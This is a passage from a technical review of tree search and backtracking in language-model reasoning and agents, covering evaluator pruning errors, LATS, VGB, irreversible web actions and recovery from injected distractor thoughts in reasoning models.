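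Crosswords were a harder test for the evaluator. Yao and colleagues used depth-first search on 20 small puzzles and pruned a state whenever GPT-4 rated any remaining clue as impossible to fill. GPT-4 sometimes gave this rating to correctly filled grids because they contained rare words. For example, it labeled "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", a misspelling of "agenda".

The search solved 4 of the 20 puzzles and got 60 percent of the words right. Without pruning, it got 41.5 percent of the words right and submitted only one correct grid. However, the search without pruning found the correct grid in four puzzles, three of which the search with pruning could not solve within its limit of 100 steps. Pruning therefore helped overall by saving steps, but it probably also prevented the search from solving some puzzles that the model was able to solve.

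### Why a wrong pruning decision is permanent

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) traces the method to much older search algorithms, and the comparison makes the risk of pruning clearer. Those algorithms also discard options based on estimates, but some can do so safely. For example, a route planner can use straight-line distance to estimate how far a town is from the destination. No road is shorter than the straight line, so if the distance travelled so far plus the straight-line distance is already longer than a known route, the planner can drop that option without risking the loss of the best route.

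A language model's score has no such property, because it is a learned guess about how promising a state looks and can be too low as easily as too high. None of the implementations that Sharon surveys computes its estimates from an explicit model of the problem, so none has a guarantee like the route planner's. Sharon also notes that beam search cannot recover a state that has left the beam. Depth-first search backtracks to the parent of a pruned state and tries the alternatives, but it doesn't reopen the pruned state, so it doesn't undo a wrong decision to prune either.

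Searches prune anyway because exploring without pruning takes a lot of computation. A beam search that keeps five states per level holds 50 states over ten levels, while a search that kept five successors of every state would have almost 10 million at the tenth level alone.

### How evaluator errors add up

The risk of pruning the right branch grows with depth. Suppose that exactly one path leads to the solution, that the model always proposes the right next step, and that the right branch survives each round of pruning with probability s, independently of the other rounds. It then survives d levels with probability s^d. If s = 0.9, its chance of surviving is 73 percent over three levels, as in the Game of 24, and 35 percent over ten.

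The risk of losing the right candidate also grows with the number of wrong ones. Suppose each wrong candidate has a 5 percent chance of outscoring the right one, independently of the others. If the search keeps only the top-scoring candidate, it loses the right one with probability 1 − 0.95^N, where N is the number of wrong candidates. That is 23 percent with 5 wrong candidates and 92 percent with 50. An evaluator that scores the right candidate above any given wrong one 95 percent of the time can therefore still usually fail to pick it from a large set.

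A wider beam changes this considerably. If the search keeps b candidates, it loses the right one only when at least b wrong ones score higher:

P(lost) = 1 − Σ C(N, k) · 0.05^k · 0.95^(N−k), summed over k = 0, …, b − 1,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the N wrong candidates.

| Beam width | Right step lost, 5 wrong candidates | Right step lost, 50 wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
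| 1 | 23% | 92% |
| 2 | 2% | 72% |
| 5 | Almost never | 10% |

Even with a beam of five, 50 wrong candidates at every level would bring s, the chance that the right branch survives a level, to about 0.9, and the branch would survive ten levels only about a third of the time. A wider beam also produces more candidates, because every state in it proposes its own successors. If each state proposes ten, a beam of one has 9 wrong candidates at each level and drops the right one 37 percent of the time, while a beam of five has about 49 and drops it 10 percent of the time. Widening the beam still helps, but it takes about five times the computation.

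The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that the evaluator's errors are independent. In the puzzle above, the evaluator underrated the right state, so all five wrong states outscored it at once. Suppose every error were like that, and the evaluator put the right state last in 5 percent of cases and first in the rest. The search would then lose the right state 5 percent of the time whether there were 5 wrong candidates or 50, and a wider beam would not help unless it kept everything. Real evaluators presumably make both this kind of error and independent ones, so a large number of candidates would do less harm than the table suggests, and a wide beam would give less protection.

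### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, controlled the evaluator's accuracy directly. They had CodeLlama-13B, an open-weight programming model, write database queries and small Python programs for GSM8K problems, and compared three ways of using an evaluator. Re-ranking generates several complete programs and returns the one with the highest score. Iterative correction revises a program over several rounds. Tree search, here a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a program piece by piece and scores each step by continuing from it to the end.

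To simulate an imperfect evaluator, Chen and colleagues calculated a true score s for each program from the known answer. The evaluator returned s with probability τ and the reversed score, 1 − s, otherwise. When τ was 0.8 or lower, tree search did worse than both simpler methods on every set of problems. At 0.9, its results improved sharply and it began to outperform them. A likely reason is that tree search acts on many scores before it has a finished program, so an early false score can commit it to a bad start.

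They then used real evaluators on two sets of database questions, Spider and BIRD. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Without an evaluator, CodeLlama's most probable program was correct for 62.3 percent of the Spider questions and 16.0 percent of the BIRD questions.

| Evaluator | Spider, re-ranking | Spider, tree search | BIRD, re-ranking | BIRD, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
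| GPT-3.5 | 58.3 | 56.2 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-3.5, shown the result of running the program | 67.0 | 66.0 | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained to evaluate and shown the result | 70.3 | 67.5 | 23.7 | 21.7 |
| Perfect evaluator | 71.0 | 76.2 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

External feedback made the biggest difference to the real evaluators. In 25 of 50 sampled pairs that CodeLlama had judged wrongly, it had preferred a program that did not run. Running each program first and rejecting those that failed removed these errors.

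Better evaluators helped both tree search and re-ranking, and often helped tree search more. But tree search had a statistically significant advantage only on Spider with the perfect evaluator. It was also slower, taking 296 seconds per BIRD question with plain CodeLlama as the evaluator, compared with 17 seconds for re-ranking.

Chen and colleagues conclude that tree search needs an evaluator with at least 90 percent accuracy. The simulation supports roughly that figure for these tasks, but reaching it may not be enough. When GPT-3.5 was given the results of running the programs, it picked the right program from a pair 90.0 percent of the time on Spider, yet tree search still did no better than re-ranking. The difference between pairwise accuracy and τ may explain part of this discrepancy. Another possible explanation is that tree search looks for high-scoring programs, so it tends to find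 wrong ones that the evaluator overrates. With the trained evaluator, re-ranking got 28 Spider questions right that tree search got wrong. On 17 of these, tree search failed because a wrong program had outscored a right one.

O3's results on BIG-Bench Mistake suggest that evaluators have improved since then, and a model of late 2026 might pass 90 percent on these tasks easily. But Chen and colleagues gave their evaluators an advantage, because the tree search completed each partial program before scoring it. In a preliminary test, the models struggled to score unfinished programs.

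### Repeated sampling overtakes guided search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that with a larger search budget, relying on an imperfect evaluator can give worse results than using none. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the model writes many complete solutions independently. Both methods used the same 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and on competition problems from MATH. At each step of the beam search, a trained evaluator chose among eight candidates for each place in the beam. One type of evaluator estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and another judged whether its steps were correct.

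The table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points of coverage, for DeepSeekMath with the first type of evaluator. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right. Level 5 has the hardest problems.

| Finished solutions per problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
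| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

With this evaluator, repeated sampling caught up with guided search on MATH at four solutions per problem. With the evaluator that judged steps, it overtook guided search on GSM8K by the time 16 solutions per problem had been sampled. Guided search trailed most on the hardest problems, where people most want search to help. It trailed by even more on unfamiliar problems, falling 32.8 points behind on level 5 when Yu and colleagues left that level out of the training data.

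An error in one of the 32 independent solutions has no effect on the others. In guided search, the same evaluator ranks every partial solution, so one bad round of selection can remove all those that would have led to the answer. Yu and colleagues looked for such rounds by completing each partial solution 4 or 16 times to see whether it could still reach the right answer. They attributed between 77 and 89 percent of the failed searches to a round in which the evaluator discarded all the workable partial solutions it had. These percentages are approximate, because some of those partial solutions may have contained mistakes and reached the right answer by luck.

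The comparison is unfair to both methods. It matches them on the number of finished solutions rather than the amount of computation, although the beam search writes eight candidates for every one it keeps. With equal computation, repeated sampling would probably have overtaken it sooner. But coverage favours repeated sampling, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions is right, and a right solution is useful only if something can identify it.

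Yu and colleagues also tried relying less on the scores by selecting partial solutions at random, with better odds for those with higher scores. With this change, the share of selection rounds that kept a workable partial solution rose by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points, depending on the problems and on how much randomness they allowed.

### An imperfect check at the end

Repeated sampling avoids pruning partial solutions, but it still needs a way to check the finished ones. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), models generated programs until one passed the original HumanEval or MBPP tests. A much larger set of tests then showed which of the accepted programs were correct.

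Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability c on each attempt, and a wrong program that passes the tests anyway with probability w. If the tests never reject a correct program, the chance that an accepted program is correct is

P(correct | passes) = c/(c + w).

With c = 0.2 and w = 0.05, this is 80 percent. More attempts make it more likely that a program will pass, but every accepted program has the same 20 percent chance of being wrong. A stronger model that is right 85 percent of the time on its first attempt would therefore always be more accurate. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models wrote fewer correct programs and that a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. Several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling.

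Across a mixed set of tasks, the accepted programs actually get worse as the number of attempts grows. The model solves the easy tasks within a few tries. Further attempts go to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one costs C. If q is the chance that the next accepted program is correct, another attempt is worthwhile only if

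q > C·(1 − q), that is, if q > C/(1 + C).

When C = 4, accepted programs have to be right more than 80 percent of the time. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was then five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they show, even though they treated computation as free. When the penalty for a wrong program was high enough, the best number was zero. The result depends on the model, though, and some models gained from many more attempts when the penalty was low. People wrote the tests in this study. Tests that a model writes for itself, as in Reflexion, can pass wrong programs and also reject correct ones.

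### Backtracking at random

If one wrong score can end a search, an obvious remedy is to let the search undo earlier steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm called VGB that does this with a mathematical guarantee. VGB adds steps one at a time and sometimes removes the latest one, with probabilities that depend on the evaluator's scores.

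For tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, the aim is to produce right answers in the same proportions as the model would if it made no mistakes, rather than to find just one. This would be easy with a perfect evaluator, whose score V(u) for a partial answer u was the model's chance of finishing it correctly. The program could choose each next step with probability proportional to the model's probability for that step times the score of the resulting partial answer. But small errors in the scores build up and spoil this method. If the evaluator slightly overrates one kind of step every time, the bias in the finished answers grows roughly with the square root of their length.

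At a partial answer u, VGB assigns a weight to every possible move:

- removing the last step has weight V(u);
- adding a step z has weight P(z | u) · V(u + z), where P is the model's probability and u + z is the extended answer.

It then picks a move at random in proportion to the weights. (In the version used for the proofs, it also does nothing half of the time.) Suppose V(u) is 0.2 and there are two possible next steps, each with probability 0.5, with scores of 0.1 and 0.3. The forward weights are 0.05 and 0.15, which add up to 0.2, the same as the weight for going back, so the algorithm goes back half of the time. If both steps instead lead to a score of 0.02, the forward weights add up to 0.02 and the algorithm goes back 91 percent of the time. When u has a high score but its next steps have much lower ones, the search usually goes back, which is how later information can correct an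 earlier mistake.

If the evaluator scores finished answers correctly, the walk visits them in the right proportions in the long run, even if the intermediate scores are too high or too low by any positive factor. Multiplying all the weights at each point u by P(u), the model's probability of writing u, gives the move from u to u + z and the move back the same weight, P(u + z) · V(u + z). A random walk with such symmetrical weights eventually spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of that point's connections. A finished answer y has only one connection, to the partial answer just before it, and its weight is P(y) · V(y), which doesn't depend on the intermediate scores. Errors of scale in those scores only affect how long the walk takes to settle.

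The main theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues bounds that time, assuming that the scores of finished answers are exact and every other score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth. For answers of H steps, about H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ) moves are enough to bring the distribution of finished answers within δ of the ideal one, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished answer, so the program has to repeat it a number of times roughly proportional to H, which makes the total number of moves grow with about the cube of H. That is slow, but some simpler methods need a number of attempts that grows exponentially.

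The second assumption rules out the mistake in the Game of 24 example. If "impossible" means a score of zero but the state can reach 24, the score is not within any factor of the truth, and the walk never enters that branch. The assumption allows a score that is much too low but not zero, though the bound becomes very weak. If a score may be 20 times too low, (1 + ε)⁴ is 160,000. The evaluator in this kind of search should therefore never give a score of exactly zero to a state that can still lead to a solution.

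The first assumption holds when a program can check the finished answer exactly, as in the Game of 24, but fails for the programming tests that Stroebl and colleagues studied. A second theorem doesn't need exact final scores, only errors that are small on average over the answers the ideal sampler would give, but its guarantee is weaker. Except for a fraction δ of the ideal sampler's answers, VGB produces each answer with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) of its ideal probability. VGB can therefore still produce right answers, but most of what it returns could be wrong, so something else has to pick out the right ones.

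Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks, such as completing strings of 32 brackets, writing test cases for a Python function, and writing a short sentence without the letter "e". VGB usually came closer to the ideal distribution or produced more coherent text than the same method without backtracking, though it mostly needed more computation. To save time, they stopped each run as soon as it reached a finished answer. The theorems do not cover this shortcut, which can bias the results. The pre-trained model that wrote the test cases and sentences had half a billion parameters, so these experiments provide little evidence about long chains of reasoning in large models.

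## What changes when search, action and self-critique are combined?

A search over text alone relies on the model's evaluation of its own steps. An agent that acts gets evidence from outside but usually follows a single path, and Reflexion's agent has to restart the whole task to use what it has learned. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) combines search, action and written reflection in a method called LATS. In LATS, an observation can correct a wrong score, and the search can return to a branch that it first scored too low. But a false lesson from one branch can spread to the others.

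### How LATS works

LATS adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, trace to programs that play Go. Such a program judges a move by playing on from it many times and averaging the results. LATS has no opponent, and each node of its tree is a state made up of the task and all the actions and observations so far. As in ReAct, thoughts count as actions. Each round has up to six operations:

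1. **Selection.** The program starts at the root and moves down the tree, taking the child with the highest selection score at each level, until it reaches a node without children.
2. **Expansion.** The model proposes n actions from that node, usually five. The environment carries out each one, and each observation creates a new child.
3. **Evaluation.** The program gives every new child a value.
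4. **Simulation.** The program continues from the most highly valued child, expanding and evaluating at each step, until the attempt ends. If the attempt succeeds, the search stops.
5. **Backing up.** If the attempt fails or only partly succeeds, the program updates the value of every node on its path.
6. **Reflection.** The model writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. The program adds the failed attempt and the reflection to the context for later rounds.

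The initial value of a state s is

V(s) = λ·LM(s) + (1 − λ)·SC(s).

LM(s) is the model's own score for how correct the trajectory looks. The model assigns it after receiving the latest observation, whereas the evaluator in Tree of Thoughts has no outside evidence. SC(s) is a self-consistency score, which is higher when the model proposes the same action several times. The weight λ was 0.5 for question answering and the Game of 24, and 0.8 for programming and shopping.

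When an attempt ends with reward r, each state on its path gets the new value

V_new(s) = (V_old(s)·(N(s) − 1) + r)/N(s),

where N(s) is the number of visits to s, including this one. The result is a running average. The initial evaluation counts as the first visit, so it makes up half of the value after one more visit and a tenth after nine more.

### How repeated visits soften an early misjudgement

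The selection score of a child s with parent p is

V(s) + w·√(ln N(p)/N(s)).

N(p) is the number of visits to the parent, ln is the natural logarithm, and w is a constant called the exploration weight. The square root is a bonus for children the search has rarely tried. A child's bonus grows when the search visits its siblings and shrinks when the search visits the child.

Suppose a state has two children, and only one leads to the answer. The evaluator scores the right child 0.2 on its first visit, while the wrong child's average stays at 0.6. With w = 1, the selection scores change as follows:

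| Visits to right child | Visits to wrong child | N(p) | Score of right child | Score of wrong child | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.43 | Wrong child |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | Wrong child |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1.38 | 1.28 | Right child |

LATS returns to the right child after three visits to the wrong one, whereas a search that kept only the best branch would have dropped the right child at the first comparison. If the new attempt receives a partial reward of 0.8, the right child's average rises to (0.2 × 1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5. Its selection score is then 1.40, compared with 1.33 for the wrong child, so the search visits it again.

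The exploration weight w determines how soon the search returns to the right child. With w = 0.5, it would return only after six visits to the wrong child, and with w = 2, it would return after two. Each extra visit can require a whole attempt at the task, so a small budget may run out before the search returns.

### Errors that more visits do not remove

Repeated visits, like the repeated ratings in Tree of Thoughts, average out random errors but not a mistake the evaluator makes every time. If each score has a fixed error b and a random error with standard deviation σ, averaging k independent scores leaves b unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of the random error to σ/√k.

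In the example above, suppose every visit to the right child returned 0.2 and every visit to the wrong one returned 0.6. The right child would then get only 8 of the first 50 visits. The search would never stop visiting it entirely, because the bonus keeps growing.

Rewards from the environment can contradict a biased evaluator, but not always, because the evaluator also chooses the steps during simulation. If it undervalues a crucial later step, every attempt through the correct child node may miss that step and fail, and the low rewards will seem to confirm the evaluator's low score for that node. In LATS's programming experiments, the reward was the share of model-written tests that a program passed. If one of those tests is wrong, a correct program gets the same reduced reward every time it is run.

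Reflections can also spread a mistake from one branch to others. In Tree of Thoughts, a bad step affects only its own branch, but LATS adds reflections to the context of later attempts wherever they start. For example, an agent might misspell a film's title in a search, find nothing and write, "Wikipedia has no page for this film. Next time I should answer from memory." Later attempts may then skip the search that would have corrected the mistake.

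The evaluator also receives the reflections as input, so it may give a low score to an attempt that searches again because a reflection recommended against it. A false reflection then misleads both the agent and the evaluator, and the branches are no longer independent. Zhou and colleagues did not report how often reflections were false, but they found that reflections on WebShop were often too generic to help.

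### LATS compared with simpler methods

The table gives the percentage of problems that GPT-3.5 solved with each method. "One attempt" means a plain chain of thought in the first column and ReAct in the others.

| Method | HotpotQA, no actions | HotpotQA, with searches | HumanEval | MBPP | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 34 | 32 | 56.9 | 67.0 | 28 |
| Reflexion | – | 51 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 35 |
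| Tree of Thoughts | 55 | 39 | 54.4 | 65.8 | – |
| LATS | 62 | 63 | 83.8 | 81.1 | 38 |

LATS came first in every column, but its HotpotQA scores do not show how it would perform without being told whether its answers were right. The environment gave the agent this feedback after each answer, and LATS could make up to 50 attempts. Huang and colleagues criticised Reflexion's test for providing the same perfect stopping signal. Extra attempts alone do not explain the result, because ReAct scored only 42 percent even when the best of 250 separate attempts was counted.

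Letting a tree search take actions did not always improve its results. Tree of Thoughts fell from 55 to 39 percent on HotpotQA when it used ReAct's search actions, although Zhou and colleagues report 49 percent for the same settings in other tables. LATS gained only one point from these actions. It reached 71 percent when it first tried to answer without them and used them only after failing. ReAct also did better with a fallback. Zhou and colleagues used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

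The programming results are stronger evidence, because the agent had only its own tests until it submitted a final program. But Tree of Thoughts did not receive the test results, so comparing it with LATS does not separate the effect of search from that of feedback. With GPT-4, LATS scored 92.7 percent on HumanEval and Reflexion scored 91.0 percent, a difference of about three problems.

LATS improved results on MBPP even though its tests could be wrong, whereas Reflexion had lowered GPT-4's score on MBPP in Shinn and colleagues' experiments. The difference may be because LATS keeps all its programs and submits the one with the highest value, so a bad revision replaces a good program only if it gets a higher value.

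On WebShop, LATS's success rate was three points higher than Reflexion's, a difference of one or two of the 50 shopping tasks. Its average score, which gives credit for each requirement the purchase meets, was 75.9, compared with 64.2 for Reflexion. The search evidently found closer matches more often than perfect ones.

Zhou and colleagues also removed one part of LATS at a time on HotpotQA.

| Version | Right answers |
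|---|---|
| Full LATS | 63% |
| No written reflection | 58% |
| Depth-first search with pruning instead of the selection rule | 42% |
| No score from the model | 37% |

The model's score mattered most. Without it, the search had to rely mainly on rewards from finished attempts, which are rare and often only record success or failure. *QLASS* (2025) addresses the same lack of feedback by calculating a value for each step from a tree of earlier trajectories. Reflection contributed the least, and a difference of five questions out of 100 could easily be due to chance.

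The depth-first version is harder to interpret because it dropped the running averages and also pruned branches permanently. *TREETHINK* (Akbudak, Ulusan and colleagues, 2026) compared Monte Carlo tree search with best-first search, which expands the highest-scoring state but keeps the others available. It tested them on formal mathematics, where a program checks finished proofs and the search can freely return to earlier steps. In the proof language Lean, Monte Carlo search proved 57.4 percent of the problems and best-first search 54.9 percent. In Isabelle, another proof language, best-first search did better, with 65.1 percent against 61.8 percent. Keeping low-scoring branches available may therefore matter more than the exact selection rule.

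Lowering the weight w from 1 to 0.5 reduced LATS's HotpotQA score to 55 percent, while raising it to 2 made no difference. In *LLM-First Search* (2025), by contrast, a weight of 0.5 did about as well as 1 on one number puzzle and better on small Sudokus.

### When the agent cannot go back

LATS depends on being able to return to any earlier state. For reasoning in text, it only has to put the earlier text back into the model's input. It can also repeat a Wikipedia search or rerun a small program without changing anything. But restoring the text doesn't undo a purchase or unsend an e-mail.

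Suppose an agent orders shoes in the wrong size and the search then returns to the product page. The agent's context no longer contains the order, but the order still stands. If the agent then orders the right size, the customer gets two pairs. Scores the search gave other branches before the purchase may also be out of date.

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) designed *WebOperator*, a search method for web agents, around the difficulty of returning to an earlier state. They point out that previous systems backtracked by resetting the site and replaying every action up to the chosen state, which is slow and fails if the page has changed in the meantime or the agent has permanently altered something.

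WebOperator postpones actions that look irreversible, such as pressing most kinds of button. After each action, it checks the requests the browser sent to the server, because some types usually change stored data. If the action changed something, WebOperator discards all earlier states and makes the current one the new root of the search tree. It also tries each return to an earlier state in a second browser tab first, comparing every page with a saved copy, and abandons the return if they don't match.

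These precautions cannot undo a mistake. Only about 37 percent of the actions that WebOperator flagged in advance changed stored data, so it postpones many harmless ones. Dihan and colleagues concede that it can also miss unusual irreversible actions. They describe the rehearsal as a reliable backup, but it can only stop the agent from returning to a state that no longer exists. If the agent has already sent the wrong order, it has to repair the damage with a further action, such as cancelling the order.

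GPT-4o completed 54.8 percent of 155 web tasks when it chose among several proposed actions at each step but never backtracked. Adding plain tree search lowered this to 51.6 percent, a drop of five tasks, and handling irreversible actions left the overall rate unchanged. A new rule for choosing the next action raised it to 58.7 percent, and rehearsed backtracking raised it to 60.0 percent, a gain of two tasks. The new rule produced the largest gain, but it also postpones irreversible actions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of that caution.

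Some environments have a built-in way to return to an earlier state. In *Clearing the Fog* (2026), the agent uses the Back button on WebShop. For database queries, the program instead moves a pointer in its stored tree, and the agent then sees only the path to that point. Moving the pointer doesn't undo changes to the database, so this is safe only if the abandoned queries made none.

### Searching over predicted states

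An agent can avoid taking irreversible actions during the search by simulating their results. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes this use of Monte Carlo search for agents, with the language model as the simulator. The best-known example is RAP, from *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023). In RAP, the same model proposes an action and then predicts the resulting state under a different prompt. The search uses the same kind of selection rule as LATS but never interacts with a real environment.

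On Blocksworld problems that take two, four or six moves, RAP with LLaMA-33B, an open-weight model, succeeded 64 percent of the time on average, while a plain chain of thought almost always failed. But RAP's predictions add another source of error, which compounds as in the toy model without recovery. If each prediction is 95 percent accurate, all six predictions in a six-move plan are right only 74 percent of the time.

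A wrong prediction can also mislead the rest of the search. RAP uses the predicted positions of the blocks to work out which moves are possible, and it rewards states that meet more of the goal's conditions. If a prediction leaves out the fact that one block is on top of another, RAP may allow an impossible move and then treat the goal as reached. In LATS, an observation could contradict that prediction.

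For math problems, Hao and colleagues had the model predict each result several times and rewarded agreement among the predictions. Again, this does not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Newer tree searches for agents

*Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) notes that LATS and RAP keep the standard selection rule, and that few later methods have changed how a search divides its budget. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) presents one of those few, a search that explores widely at first and concentrates on the best branches as the budget runs out.

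Its evaluator also works differently. Because models tend to give their own work high marks, it estimates how much the latest action has improved on the previous state:

V(child) = Φ(V(parent) + Δ),

where Δ is the estimated improvement and Φ keeps the result within a fixed range. If the value has not risen, the search tries other branches, and if it has, the search continues deeper. An action that found nothing new then can't score well just because the earlier work was good. But each value builds on the last, so a false improvement early on raises the value of everything after it.

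*Agent Alpha* (2026), a search method for agents that operate computers, has the evaluator score all the children of a state together, because separate scores are unstable. It also replaces the running average with the highest value found so far, on the grounds that in an average, good earlier values can hide a fatal action. The drawback is that a maximum never falls. If a branch receives scores of 0.3, 0.3 and a mistaken 0.9, later low scores can reduce its average of 0.5 but not its maximum of 0.9.

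A larger search budget does not always improve accuracy. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), a search using the small model Llama 2 7B and a trained evaluator became less accurate on GSM8K at the largest budget. It scored 53.6 percent, barely above the 53.4 percent achieved by choosing the best of several complete solutions. A variant that divides its visits evenly among the remaining candidates and repeatedly drops the weaker half kept improving and reached 58.4 percent.

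*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) removes the selection formula. The model reads a short summary of every saved state, chooses a state to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. The program restores the path to that state and, for coding tasks, a saved copy of the project's files. The model then continues without seeing the other branches. Unlike in LATS, it is therefore protected from most of their text, but a false summary can still influence which state it chooses and what instruction it writes.

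The experiments compared TreeFlex with ReAct and with FoldAgent, which hands subtasks to temporary branches and keeps only a report from each. They used a 4-billion-parameter model trained for research questions and a 9-billion-parameter model trained for coding tasks.

| Agent | Research questions answered | Searches and page reads per attempt | Coding tasks solved | Minutes per coding attempt |
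|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 41.5% | 5.4 | – | – |
| FoldAgent | 42.8% | 12.8 | 43.3% | 6.4 |
| TreeFlex | 48.8% | 30.4 | 54.9% | 29.3 |

TreeFlex used far more computation, but this did not explain its whole lead on the research questions. Five ReAct attempts, combined by taking the most common answer, used 27.0 searches and page reads and scored 44.0 percent. On the coding tasks, much of the difference may come from how well the prompts suited the model. Before training, FoldAgent solved 31.7 percent with its original prompt and 49.5 percent with a better one, close to TreeFlex's 51.1 percent. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, and their models are much smaller than the strongest systems of late 2026.

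It is also unclear how much of TreeFlex's success comes from backtracking to an earlier state. The share of its coding attempts that backtracked at least once fell from 43.0 to 12.2 percent after training, while the success rate rose by 3.8 points. Backtracking could explain all of the 11.6-point lead over FoldAgent only if nearly all of that 12.2 percent succeeded and would have failed without it. Some of the benefit probably came from working in a shorter context that left out failed work.

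## Do models trained to reason recover from bad thoughts in their own reasoning?

When TreeFlex backtracks, its program gives the model a context without the failed branch. A reasoning model working by itself writes a step, checks it, rejects it and tries another in one long text, so the rejected step stays in its context. In the apple problem, a model might write "23 − 20 = 13, and 13 + 6 = 19. Wait, 23 − 20 is 3, so the answer is 9."

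A model that keeps a rejected step instead of pruning it can return to an idea it wrongly dismissed. The disadvantage is that the work and the checks share the same text, so if a bad thought changes which problem the model is working on, the model may check its work against the wrong problem.

Three groups have planted bad thoughts in the reasoning of models trained to reason, and their results seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues found that models lost up to 92 percent of their accuracy. In Li and Goyal's tests, models recovered about three-quarters of the time in mathematics, but the rate varied hugely between models. Von Recum and colleagues found near-complete recovery. Much of the conflict comes from differences in where the bad text was placed and how much of it there was.

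### Recognising a bad thought and following it anyway

Yang and colleagues mainly tested five R1-Distill models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, which had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The questions came from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. They inserted each thought before the model had written any reasoning of its own.

They wrote the uninformative thoughts by hand and took the irrelevant ones from R1-Distill models' reasoning about other questions. To make the misdirecting thoughts, they had OpenAI's o4-mini change each question slightly and R1-Distill models solve the changed version. They took the incorrect thoughts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's failed attempts. They also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts to 10, 33 and 66 percent of their length.

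When asked directly about a thought, the models usually recognised that it was unhelpful, and larger models did better. The exception was incorrect thoughts, which the models judged much less accurately than they solved the same questions from scratch.

The models were far worse at recovering from bad thoughts than at identifying them. Without an injected thought, every model's average accuracy was above 70 percent. Every kind of injected thought lowered accuracy, and irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts did the most damage. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92 percent relative to the original, so a model that normally scores 80 percent would drop to about 6 percent. Large models could identify irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly but still followed them.

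A full-length thought is a severe test because the printed examples end with a final answer, so the model takes over where reasoning normally stops. Short thoughts also harmed performance, and larger models handled them worse than smaller ones. After the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, the smallest of the five models scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Two other families of reasoning models showed a similar tendency. The tendency weakened as the thoughts got longer, and model size made little difference at full length.

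Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's successes and 30 of its failures after short irrelevant thoughts. In 16 of the successes, the model identified that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, its thinking never returned to the right question, but it worked the problem out properly in the response that followed. The other five were lucky guesses. In 28 of the failures, the model continued with the irrelevant thought.

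In 29 of those 30 failures, the model stopped to reconsider at least once, but it only re-examined its work on the wrong question. A safety experiment in the same study showed a similar pattern, in which the smallest model in each family was the least distracted by harmful content.

### A distraction partway through

Li and Goyal interrupted a model's reasoning and inserted a distractor, the first fifth of the model's reasoning about a different question. They placed it at the very start or 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the way through. The table shows some of the results on 200 mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved on every attempt. Recovery is the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer. The ordinary score is the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks without the distractor.

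| Model | Ordinary score | Recovery, distractor at the start | Recovery, distractor 60% in | Average of all five positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 71.0 | 91.5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 32.5 | 81.0 | 71.8 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 44.0 | 67.0 | 60.6 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.6 | 48.5 | 82.5 | 73.5 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 21.0 | 90.5 | 69.8 |
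| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 29.3 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 16.5 | 41.0 | 33.4 |

Recovery averaged 74.9 percent across all 15 models, and 59.1 percent across 14 models on programming problems. A high ordinary score did not predict good recovery. AM-Thinking-32B was the best of the 15 at mathematics but the second worst at recovering, while Qwen3-1.7B, a much weaker model, almost always recovered.

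The table also helps explain why larger models did worse in Yang and colleagues' study. When the distractor came first, the largest Qwen3 and R1-Qwen models recovered much less often than the smaller models in their families. When it came later in the reasoning, this pattern reversed among the R1-Qwen models, and the gap among the Qwen3 models shrank from 64.5 points to 17.5. Larger size therefore seems to hurt recovery mainly when the model has not yet written anything about its real question.

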